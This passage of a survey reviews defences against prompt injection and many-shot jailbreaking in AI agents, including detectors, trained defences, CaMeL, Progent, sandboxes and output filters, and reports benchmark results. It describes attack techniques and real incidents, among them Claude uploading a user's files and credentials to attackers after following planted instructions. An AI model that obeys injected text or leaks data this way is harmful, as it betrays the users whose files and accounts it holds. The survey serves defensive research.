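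The protection is correspondingly weak. In tests by He and colleagues with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, spotlighting lowered the average success rate of five fixed attacks from 33.29% to 29.14%, though one of the five succeeded slightly more often. Sandwiching helped more, lowering the average to 17.10%. When there was no attack, spotlighting reduced the share of tasks the model completed from 61.86% to 57.73%.

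A delimiter only works if the model gives it more weight than the wording of the text inside it. Ye and colleagues found that style usually outweighs even the labels of the chat template, which helps explain why improvised markers do little. Adding such measures to a model with better training doesn't necessarily help either. Guo and colleagues found that, after their hierarchy training, sandwiching and similar additions brought small gains in robustness but larger losses in ability, and some made both worse.

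### Detectors and the work they discard

A detector is a guard model that looks for injections. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the makers of PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard and a detector from the company Protect AI all fine-tuned BERT, a small language model that classifies text, on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Google's Model Armor and Microsoft's Prompt Shields are commercial services for the same job. Detectors are quick, with PromptGuard and PIGuard adding roughly a second to AgentDojo tasks that took the small Qwen model four to eight seconds.

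Other detectors examine the main model's internal workings as it processes text. Attention Tracker, for instance, uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. It separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that it missed 69% of attacks on a harder set, and that an attacker could raise that to 100% just by adding separator tokens. Role probes like those of Ye and colleagues could also be used to detect attacks, but most developers who rent a model can't run checks of this kind.

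What happens after an alarm matters as much as the alarm. He and colleagues tested several defences against ChatInject, an attack that imitates the chat template. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Attack success rate | User tasks finished under attack | User tasks finished with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Spotlighting | 45.71% | 28.33% | 57.73% |
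| PromptGuard | 0.24% | 16.19% | 63.92% |
| PIGuard | 1.43% | 30.95% | 63.92% |
| PIPETTE (training) | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

PromptGuard blocked nearly every attack, but the agent using it finished only 16.19% of users' tasks under attack, about half as many as with no defence. This is because PromptGuard discards the entire tool result when its detector flags any part of it. If someone has planted a command in a hotel's listing, the agent loses the price and address too. An attacker who can't get past PromptGuard can therefore still stop the user's work by planting text that triggers the detector. Tests without attacks would miss this problem, since PromptGuard didn't reduce task completion in them.

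PromptGuard was also much less effective against attacks worded differently. An attack that presents its command as an important message succeeded 20.00% of the time, and one that uses knowledge of the agent's tools succeeded 31.19% of the time.

The effect of false alarms on harmless text is harder to estimate. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and Protect AI's detector cut the number of clean tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model they tested. A study by He and colleagues found that PIGuard caused no loss with Qwen3-4B and a loss of about five percentage points with a Llama model. The two teams used different models and a different mix of tasks, so a developer would have to measure the loss in their own product.

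### Why fixed lists of attacks overstate protection

Most of these defences looked strong at first because their designers tested them on existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks, which are adjusted in response to each defence. The attacker proposes texts, scores how close each came to succeeding, then revises the best ones and repeats. The team used mathematical optimization, reinforcement learning and an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites promising attacks. They also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

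Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority. StruQ failed in every case tested. PIGuard was the most resistant detector, with an attack success rate of 71%. On a selected subset of scenarios used to compare methods, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human contestants collectively succeeded every time.

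The successful injections suggest why the old lists misled people. One that beat sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to finish before it could do what the user asked. Repeating the user's request doesn't help there, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request. Another, which got past Protect AI's detector, described a company policy under which rescheduling a meeting required deleting a certain file. It looks like office mail, and a detector strict enough to flag it would flag much real office mail too. Neither injection resembles the "ignore previous instructions" style that fills the standard lists, so a defence that has learned that style will score well on those lists but can still miss injections like these.

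The evidence for the instruction hierarchy has the same problem, though the hierarchy was not among the twelve. Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which existing attacks, without any adaptation, scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 against GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model with hierarchy training. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) also note that many defences first reported as effective later showed limited robustness.

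Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so their 90% figures are not estimates of what an operator should expect. They gave their attackers a large computing budget and, when attacking detectors, the detector's confidence score after each try, neither of which a stranger sending emails has.

AutoDojo, the benchmark that Ma and colleagues built on AgentDojo, uses a more realistic attacker, who doesn't know which defence is in place or what the user will ask, and learns only whether an injection succeeded. In each of six rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviews a ranking of earlier attempts, suggests possible reasons some failed, and writes a new one. The software scores each text over several user requests because a real attacker plants a single text that users with different requests may encounter.

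PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but even the modest attacker in AutoDojo succeeded 28.0% of the time. The table compares fixed and adaptive attacks across the studies. DataFilter is a language model that tries to delete injected commands and leave the rest of the text intact.

| Defence | Test | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
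| Spotlighting | AgentDojo | as low as 1% | above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta-SecAlign | AgentDojo | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta-SecAlign | Written answers | 28.9% | 94.0% | Peng and colleagues |
| SecOPD | Written answers | 1.3% | 9.0% | Peng and colleagues |
| PIGuard | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| Protect AI | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 7.2% | 15.4% | Ma and colleagues |
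| DataFilter | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |

Some of the 28.0% reflects a weak model behind the detector. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard's figure rose only to 4.6%. The opposite mistake is also easy to make. The fixed attack succeeded just 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence at all, so any filter tested on that model would have looked excellent. (Defences that restrict the agent's actions generally held up better than the filters.)

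Attacks also succeed more often when the user's request leaves the action to outside text. When a request named the action and all its details, such as a new postal address, AutoDojo got past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini 17.3% of the time. When the user told the agent to carry out whatever a to-do list said, the rate was 54.2%. People buy agents largely for this second kind of task. It requires the agent to look for instructions in outside text, so an attacker can add an item to the list without making it sound like a command to an AI.

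### More attacks or more varied ones

If fixed lists of attacks are too narrow, the natural remedy is to generate many more and train on them. He et al. tested this in November 2026. They ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on two small models and kept every injection that worked. They then trained each model on each collection, once by reinforcement learning and once by fine-tuning on correct answers. They tested the trained models with three attacks not used in training, on 40 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo.

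PISmith was the more effective attack, breaking 68.75% of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer. Yet in three of the four set-ups, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack. The table converts the published percentages into hijacked tasks out of 40, under whichever of the three attacks did best. The last column is for the attack tool in the researchers' own system, PIPETTE.

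| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Attacks collected (Qwen3-4B / Llama-8B) | 4,282 / 1,671 | 7,132 / 1,783 | 8,299 / 2,112 |

These counts are weaker evidence than "three of four" suggests. On Llama-8B, the two older tools collected almost the same number of attacks, and the results differ by one or two tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith's collection was much larger, but it did worse by eight tasks in one comparison and better by one in the other. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, cautions that the test was small and that the researchers picked tasks that simple attacks had already broken. The experiment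 is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that a larger collection does harm.

The case for variety is stronger. He and colleagues suspected that the older tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished, and only changed the words. PIPETTE has a language model describe how each successful attack works. It then breaks those descriptions down into 32 basic techniques and estimates how fully the known techniques explain a new attack *d*. That estimate, ES(*d*), runs from 0 to 1. The attack tool earns an extra reward of:

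1 − ES(*d*) if the attack succeeds, and 0 if it fails

Rewording an old trick therefore earns almost nothing extra. Models trained on PIPETTE's attacks had the fewest hijacked tasks in all four set-ups. PIPETTE's collections of attacks were also the largest. This is evidence that size itself isn't the problem, but it also makes the effect of variety harder to isolate.

Training a model to resist injections can make it much less useful. Fine-tuning Llama-8B on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of clean tasks it finished from 40.21% to 15.46%. He et al. think that models learn to give up when data looks suspicious, which stops both the attack and the user's task. The full PIPETTE system trains the agent to check its latest tool result for instructions, then check that each planned action serves the user's request. It also scores individual tokens, much as SecOPD does. With it, Llama-8B finished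 41.24% of clean tasks and Qwen3-4B finished 64.95%, both slightly more than before training.

On AgentDojo's larger set of 420 pairs, fixed attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on both models. Adaptive attacks with about 250 tries per task succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 vulnerable pairs, depending on the model and the attack. The highest rate was on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where PIPETTE reduced it from 92.5% to 10%. These are among the best results for any trained defence, but the attacking model had only 4 billion parameters. A company defending a product should expect attackers to rent a much stronger model.

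### What partial protection is worth

A defense can be worth using even if some attacks still get through. The best evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini and split a bounty, usually $510, among those who broke each combination of model and task type. The attackers tried to make the model violate a higher-ranked instruction, for example by revealing a secret. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% after hierarchy training, and 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model also checked the answers.

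The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, and then to 0.2% with the monitor, so the average number of attempts per success rose from about 67 to 250, and then to 500. The extra attempts take a human attacker more time and give the operator more chances to notice. Nasr and colleagues still call detectors useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks, even though their own attacks often got past them.

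The argument is weaker when software makes the attempts. Guo and colleagues also trained an automated attacker against their improved model, and the attacker's success rate kept rising during training, though more slowly with the monitor in place. An attacker also needs to search only once if the finished text works on many users, and AutoDojo's scoring rewards such text. Narisetty and colleagues write that a defence that weakens under repeated attempts "reduces incidents; it does not bound them." One success in 500 attempts may be acceptable for an assistant that only summarizes the news, but not for one that can pay bills, because an attacker can easily send 500 automated emails to reach somebody's bank account.

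## Restricting what a misled model can do

Training and filters reduce the number of successful injections, but some will still succeed, so developers also have to limit what a misled model can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service employee who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, and the employee will occasionally believe one. The company therefore uses software to cap refunds, and the cap applies even when the employee believes a lie.

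Ordinary code can restrict an agent by checking each tool call the model writes against fixed rules before running it. Persuasive wording has no effect on this code if it only compares names, addresses and amounts. The hard part is writing rules that stop the attacker without blocking the user's work.

### CaMeL makes the plan before anyone opens the email

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an assistant into two models. The privileged model can call tools and is never shown outside text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) uses the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

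The privileged model reads only that request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. In plain words, the program is:

1. *email* = the last email in the inbox
2. *address* = Bob's address, which the quarantined model looks for in *email*
3. Send a reminder about tomorrow's meeting to *address*

The plan is fixed before either model processes the email. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but that model has no tools, and the plan has no forwarding step.

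The one attack still open is an email that gets the quarantined model, which must return an address, to return the attacker's instead of Bob's. Under Willison's original proposal, the message would then go to the attacker. This hardly matters if the message is a reminder, but it does if the message contains a confidential document.

CaMeL's developers found this gap and closed it by attaching a record to every value in the program. The record, called a capability, lists where the value came from and who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their sources:

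| Value | Source | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reminder | The user's request | Yes |
| *email* | The inbox | No |
| *address* | The quarantined model, reading *email* | No |

Before step 3, the software checks the rule for sending email, which requires a trusted recipient. If *address* is on the user's list of trusted contacts, the software sends the reminder. Otherwise, it asks the user.

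CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team's agent that investigates an alert at length, then fails at the last step because nobody approved disconnecting the affected computer. The paper's extension to CaMeL checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it describes that path to the privileged model, which can then add the missing approval. The extension can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes.

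CaMeL protects only against what its rules cover, and someone has to write and maintain those rules. It also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which is wrong if the user has pasted in a stranger's text. Narisetty and colleagues add that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two ways to leak information from it indirectly, one of which works by triggering an error.

By design, CaMeL also does not address false statements in the text an agent writes. If a user asks for a summary of a supplier's email, an injection could put a false bank account number in the summary. The user may then pay the wrong person, even though the agent misused no tool.

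### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Fixing the plan in advance rules out some useful work. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the privileged model can't plan the steps because it isn't allowed to read the list. Other tasks need the user's approval because an email determines an important detail.

CaMeL's developers reported that, with OpenAI's o3 model, it finished 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. Ma and colleagues found much larger drops in task completion with other models. Their results below also include Progent, a lighter system of permission rules. The attack figures are for AutoDojo's adaptive attacks.

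| Model | Tasks finished: no defence | Tasks finished: Progent | Tasks finished: CaMeL | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: Progent | Attack success: CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
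| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

CaMeL provides strong protection. The only attacks that got past it were in the travel setting, and on GPT-5.4-mini the adaptive attacks did no better than a fixed one. This suggests that the successful attacks exploited gaps in the travel rules and that their wording mattered little.

Whether CaMeL's protection justifies the loss in completed tasks depends on the model. It stopped attacks that otherwise succeeded half the time on GPT-4o-mini. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely worked even without CaMeL, and adding it lowered task completion by 30 percentage points. A stronger privileged model may write better plans, which would help explain the small loss with o3, but the two teams also used different sets of tasks.

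### Progent's permission rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may take, and Progent blocks any call that no rule permits.

In an example from the Progent paper, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a colleague's email. The rules at first permit only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes new rules that permit reading 20 recent emails and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the 20 emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

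Because a language model writes the rules, an attacker might try to mislead that model too. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each proposed policy *P*′ with the current policy *P*. It applies the change automatically only if:

calls permitted by *P*′ ⊆ calls permitted by *P*

A change that permits new calls needs approval. Such changes made up 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests, few enough that a person could plausibly review them.

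Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for new permissions, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore could not block anything, and the low rate depended on the rule-writing model rarely proposing a harmful permission. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it, but a reviewer in an experiment probably pays closer attention than a user during a normal workday.

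Some harmful calls fit the rules. For example, the Slack rule fixes the recipient but permits any text, so an injected email could still put a false deadline in the summary. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent doesn't address attacks that only change what the agent writes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which are easy to get wrong when written by hand.

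OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription about to lapse and renews it. The agent may be allowed to pay that vendor, and the amount may be within its limit, but nobody authorized it to enter a new contract. OpenAI recommends giving the agent short-lived credentials for its current task and requiring separate approval for a new commitment. This follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

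Progent's small effect on task completion in the table may also not carry over to less predictable work. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, Ma and colleagues found that Progent cut the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini finished from 46.7% to 6.7%. CaMeL, which needs rules written for each setting, finished none in an earlier test by AgentDyn's developers.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can also remove a dangerous combination of abilities before writing any detailed rules. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, within one session, an agent working unsupervised should have at most two of these three properties:

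- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An email assistant that reads all incoming mail and sends replies takes in untrusted text, has access to private data, and can communicate with outsiders. Its developer could let it read only mail from trusted senders, run it without access to private data, let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. Each restriction blocks a step between a stranger's email and a leak. An agent's capabilities can also change during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

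The rule is easy to apply, but developers can easily misjudge which capabilities it covers. Microsoft's Copilot had no tool for sending email in the EchoLeak attack, yet it leaked data through an image's address, so a developer has to count links as communication. Meta notes that the rule doesn't prevent less severe harms, such as misinformation in an agent's answer, and that it suits background agents poorly because nobody is there to approve their actions.

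### Sandboxes and outbound links

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes two examples. Claude Code, a coding agent, can write files only in its workspace when sandboxed, and has no network access by default. Claude Cowork, which is for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user has chosen. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine, so a model following an injected instruction to steal them would not find them there.

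A leak from Cowork shows that a sandbox does not always fully isolate a successful injection, though Anthropic has described one inside Claude Code's sandbox as "fully isolated". Cowork's network rules permitted traffic to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to function. An outside report showed that a file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network check allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the session's own credentials.

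The same problem affects any useful channel. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that permits outgoing email, which an injection can still exploit by making the model send sensitive data in a plausible message. Blocking all email would prevent the leak but make an email assistant useless.

Links need their own rule because, as in EchoLeak, the address itself can contain private data. A list of trusted sites helps, but some of those sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which the agent can load an address automatically only if that exact address appears in an index of public web addresses. An independent crawler with no access to users' conversations builds the index. If an attacker tricks the model into putting someone's private details in an address, the resulting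 address is very unlikely to be in the index.

If the address isn't in the index, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user. This check limits leaks through the address, but a public page can still contain an injection or a false claim.

### Asking the user

Most of these systems ask the user for approval when no rule covers an action. This works best when the requests are rare and easy to judge. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably legitimate, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, but Anthropic also reports that users paid less attention as the requests piled up. Sandboxing cut the number of requests by 84%, because users no longer had to approve actions that the sandbox already contained.

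A user can also introduce the attack unknowingly. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like ordinary shared work, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. The prompt included a step to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 repeat runs.

A second confirmation might not have helped, because the employee already believed the task was legitimate. CaMeL would also have treated the pasted prompt as the user's request, although a rule about recipients might have stopped the upload. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access work in such a case.

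### Output filtering and the April 2026 evaluation

An output filter checks the model's answer before anyone receives it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared such a filter with other common defences. The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, in the system prompt of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. A second copy of the model tried to extract the secrets with direct prompt injection. It sent ten attacks per round and revised those that had come closest to succeeding. In total, the researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations.

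They scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 0.30 for each secret it contained and smaller amounts for the chatbot's name or phrases from its instructions. The table shows when the attacker first scored at least 0.9, which in practice meant getting all three secrets.

| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Input filter (fixed patterns and a model) | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
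| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority labels in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All of the above except "none", without an output filter | Not within 500 rounds |
| Output filter alone | Not within 500 rounds |
| All defences, with the output filter | Not within 500 rounds |

Every single defence that relied on the model to protect the secrets eventually failed. But the priority labels were only words in the prompt, so their failure is weak evidence about models trained on the instruction hierarchy. The combination without an output filter did better than the paper's summary suggests. It leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its worst score was 0.10, which is too low to include a whole secret.

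The output filter blocked any answer that contained text from the system prompt. Nothing leaked in what Deep and colleagues count as 15,000 attacks, though they also describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. The filter works by comparing text, which an attacker's instructions to the model can't change, so it works even when an attack gets the model to output the whole system prompt.

But the filter and the scoring looked for almost the same thing, so a perfect result was close to guaranteed. If the model had spelled out a password letter by letter or encoded it, the filter could have missed it and the scoring could have counted the answer as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both checks miss encoded and reworded leaks. Most of these researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

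The filter also requires a list of secrets in advance. A developer can provide one for the passwords in a system prompt, but not for every private fact that might arrive in future emails. The filter also doesn't stop a model from deleting a file or paying the wrong person. For passwords, the paper's simpler remedy is to keep them out of the prompt and let separate software use them.

The evaluation is stronger evidence about how long a test should run. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, the worst score was 0.05 after 25 rounds but 0.95 by round 277, so a developer who stopped after 25 rounds would have thought the secrets were safe.

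### How hard researchers have tested these defences

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues argued that researchers were repeating the mistake they had made with filters and trained models, because most of the headline results for CaMeL, Progent and similar systems came from attacks that did not adapt to the defense. Fixed rules are probably harder to beat than a detector, because the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules permit, but that expectation still needed to be tested with adaptive attacks.

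They then tested Progent with an attack designed for it. The injected text presented the attacker's action as a necessary step that the user had already authorized, in the hope that the rule-writing model would permit it. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and to write the rules, and ran the whole test three times:

| Setting | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
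|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but that attack was weak and did worse on average than the fixed one. This was probably because the gentler wording meant to mislead the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. The workspace results are not evidence that Progent works, since no attack succeeded there even without it. Under the fixed attack, Progent reduced the share of user tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

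The AutoDojo results are better evidence because they cover more models and an attacker that revises its text. They also support the idea that fixed rules are harder to beat. On AgentDojo's tasks, the adaptive attacks succeeded at most 7.7% of the time against Progent and 1.8% against CaMeL. On AgentDyn's tasks, they reached 12.7% against Progent with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 59.1% with no defence. But AutoDojo's attacker isn't given information about which defence it faces. Narisetty and colleagues describe a harder test they had not run, in which an attacker knows the rules and reaches its goal using only actions the rules permit.

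### Gemini's layers compared with ChatGPT's and Claude's

Companies usually combine several of these measures. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, from November 2026, gives the example of a user who asks why an electricity bill was so high. To answer, Gemini has to look through old emails, download statements from the utility's website and analyse them.

Gemini browses and runs code in an isolated virtual machine in Google's cloud. Detectors scan emails, files and web pages before the planning model reads them, and further checks help the model treat this content as information rather than instructions. If an injection still gets through, fixed rules outside the model restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send data to.

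Policy Guardian inspects commands and file changes before they take effect. Fixed rules quickly approve routine ones, and a language model checks doubtful ones against the user's request and the session so far. The Action Safety Agent checks actions on websites and in connected apps against the original request and the steps already taken. It asks the user before any action with serious consequences, even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that site. When Gemini reaches the utility's login page, it hands control of the browser to the user.

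Gemini's planning model reads outside text, while the privileged model in CaMeL, which Google DeepMind also developed, never does. Gemini can therefore change its plan when that text contains something unexpected, but an injection can also influence the plan, so more depends on the later checks. Some of those checks also use language models, which an attacker may be able to mislead with the same text.

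OpenAI and Anthropic describe similar combinations, with different emphases:

| | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude Code and Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Virtual machine in Google's cloud | Sandbox for apps that ChatGPT creates or uses | Sandbox on the user's computer; virtual machine for Cowork |
| Sending data out | Fixed rules on addresses | Automatic loading only of known public addresses | Network off by default in Claude Code's sandbox; approved destinations in Cowork |
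| Risky actions | A model checks them and asks the user about serious ones | Asks the user or blocks if private data would leave | Asks the user, or approves safer actions automatically |

OpenAI has the most precise published rule for links, while Anthropic relies more on limiting what the agent can reach. Google's design has the most detailed checks on individual actions. Google's security teams planted injections in documents, emails and web pages before launch, but Google hasn't published how often these attacks succeeded, so outsiders can't tell how often an attack gets past all the layers.

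Anthropic's account is the most useful to other developers because it includes failures. The widely used isolation software held up, while the network filter Anthropic wrote itself let the Cowork files out.

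## Long inputs that weaken a model's rules

The injections described so far have to persuade the model to do something. An attacker can also weaken a model's rules by making its input longer, sometimes with text that contains no instructions. A long series of examples can teach the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and a large amount of harmless text around a harmful request can make a refusal less likely. If the input exceeds the context window, software may also delete the system prompt containing the rules before the model reads anything. Training can help against examples and padding but not against deletion, because the model never receives the deleted rules.

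### Many-shot jailbreaking

Language models pick up patterns from their input. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next English word too, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many-shot jailbreaking uses it to get around safety training. The attacker fills the prompt with invented examples of a model complying with harmful requests, each called a "shot", then adds the question they want answered.

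In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested this attack on Claude 2.0 and other models of the time. Five shots had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. About 128 shots were enough to make every tested model, including GPT-4, give answers typical of a malevolent personality. For dangerous requests, the share of harmful answers was still rising when the prompt reached nearly 70,000 tokens. Prompts that long were impossible in early 2023, when context windows held only about 4,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024).

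The basic attack requires API access, since the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude apps don't let users insert invented turns. The exact format of those turns matters little. When Anil and colleagues translated the "user" and "assistant" labels, swapped them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", extra shots still strengthened the attack at about the same rate. A filter that looks for the usual labels therefore won't stop an attacker who uses different ones.

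### How the attack grows with the number of examples

The attack follows a power law. For *n* examples, Anil and colleagues found that on average:

−log P(harmful answer) ≈ *C* · *n*⁻ᵅ + *K*

A lower value means a more likely harmful answer. *C* sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, and α sets how quickly more examples help. *K* is a floor that no number of examples can get below. With the invented values *C* = 4, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0, the law gives:

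| Examples | −log P | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 77.9% |

These percentages are only an illustration. The researchers measured the probability that a model would give particular harmful answers word for word, which is much lower than the probability that it would give some harmful answer.

The law is useful for judging defences. If training doubles *C* to 8, the attacker needs 64 examples instead of 16 to reach a probability of 36.8%, which is only a minor obstacle. If training instead halves α to 0.25, reaching 36.8% takes 256 examples, and 77.9% takes 65,536. Raising *K* to 2 would keep the probability below 13.5% no matter how long the prompt became.

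Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised *C* and left α about the same, as did training on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. Larger models had a larger α, so they needed fewer examples. The same kind of law described harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions, which suggests that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the general ability to learn from examples. Suppressing that ability would make a model worse at much of its normal work.

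### Whether the examples or the length does the damage

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran something close to the test for structural attacks by changing the filler's meaning but not its length. They gave Llama and Qwen models up to 128,000 tokens of harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, a single pair repeated hundreds of times, ordinary prose, or nonsense Latin placeholder text. They then asked one of 50 clearly harmful questions.

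On the Llama models, harmless examples and nonsense text worked at least as well as harmful examples. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of examples within the same number of tokens, the attack's success depended mainly on the total length. A filter that searches prompts for harmful examples would miss most of these attacks.

The prompts in these comparisons also opened with an instruction written to jailbreak the model. When that instruction was innocuous instead, the models mostly resisted until the input came near its maximum length. The filler was therefore usually strengthening a semantic attack rather than acting as a structural attack on its own. Longer inputs were not always more dangerous. With the jailbreaking instruction and question-and-answer filler, success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the limit.

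In the original experiments, the content of the examples mattered more. Examples about discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to help with deception, but examples from many other topics did. Kim and colleagues suggest the difference comes from the data, because they used public datasets, while Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write new examples.

The target model's training probably matters too. Before instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), Llama-3.1-8B was vulnerable to harmful examples but resisted harmless ones. After tuning, it resisted harmful examples better and harmless ones less well. Developers may have trained it against the known attack but left it exposed to other long inputs. Many-shot jailbreaking therefore remains a mixed attack, but how much of its effect comes from length varies by model.

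### Fine-tuning and input cleaning

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got better results from training than the original team. They combined it with input cleaning, in which software strips the model's real role labels from a user's message, so the attacker has to make up substitutes that weren't in the model's training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and attacks with real and made-up labels, with each attack ending in a proper answer.

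The table shows how often the model still gave an appropriate answer to the longest attacks, of up to 48 shots, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| What the attack tries to get | Neither defence | Cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful answers, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful answers, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
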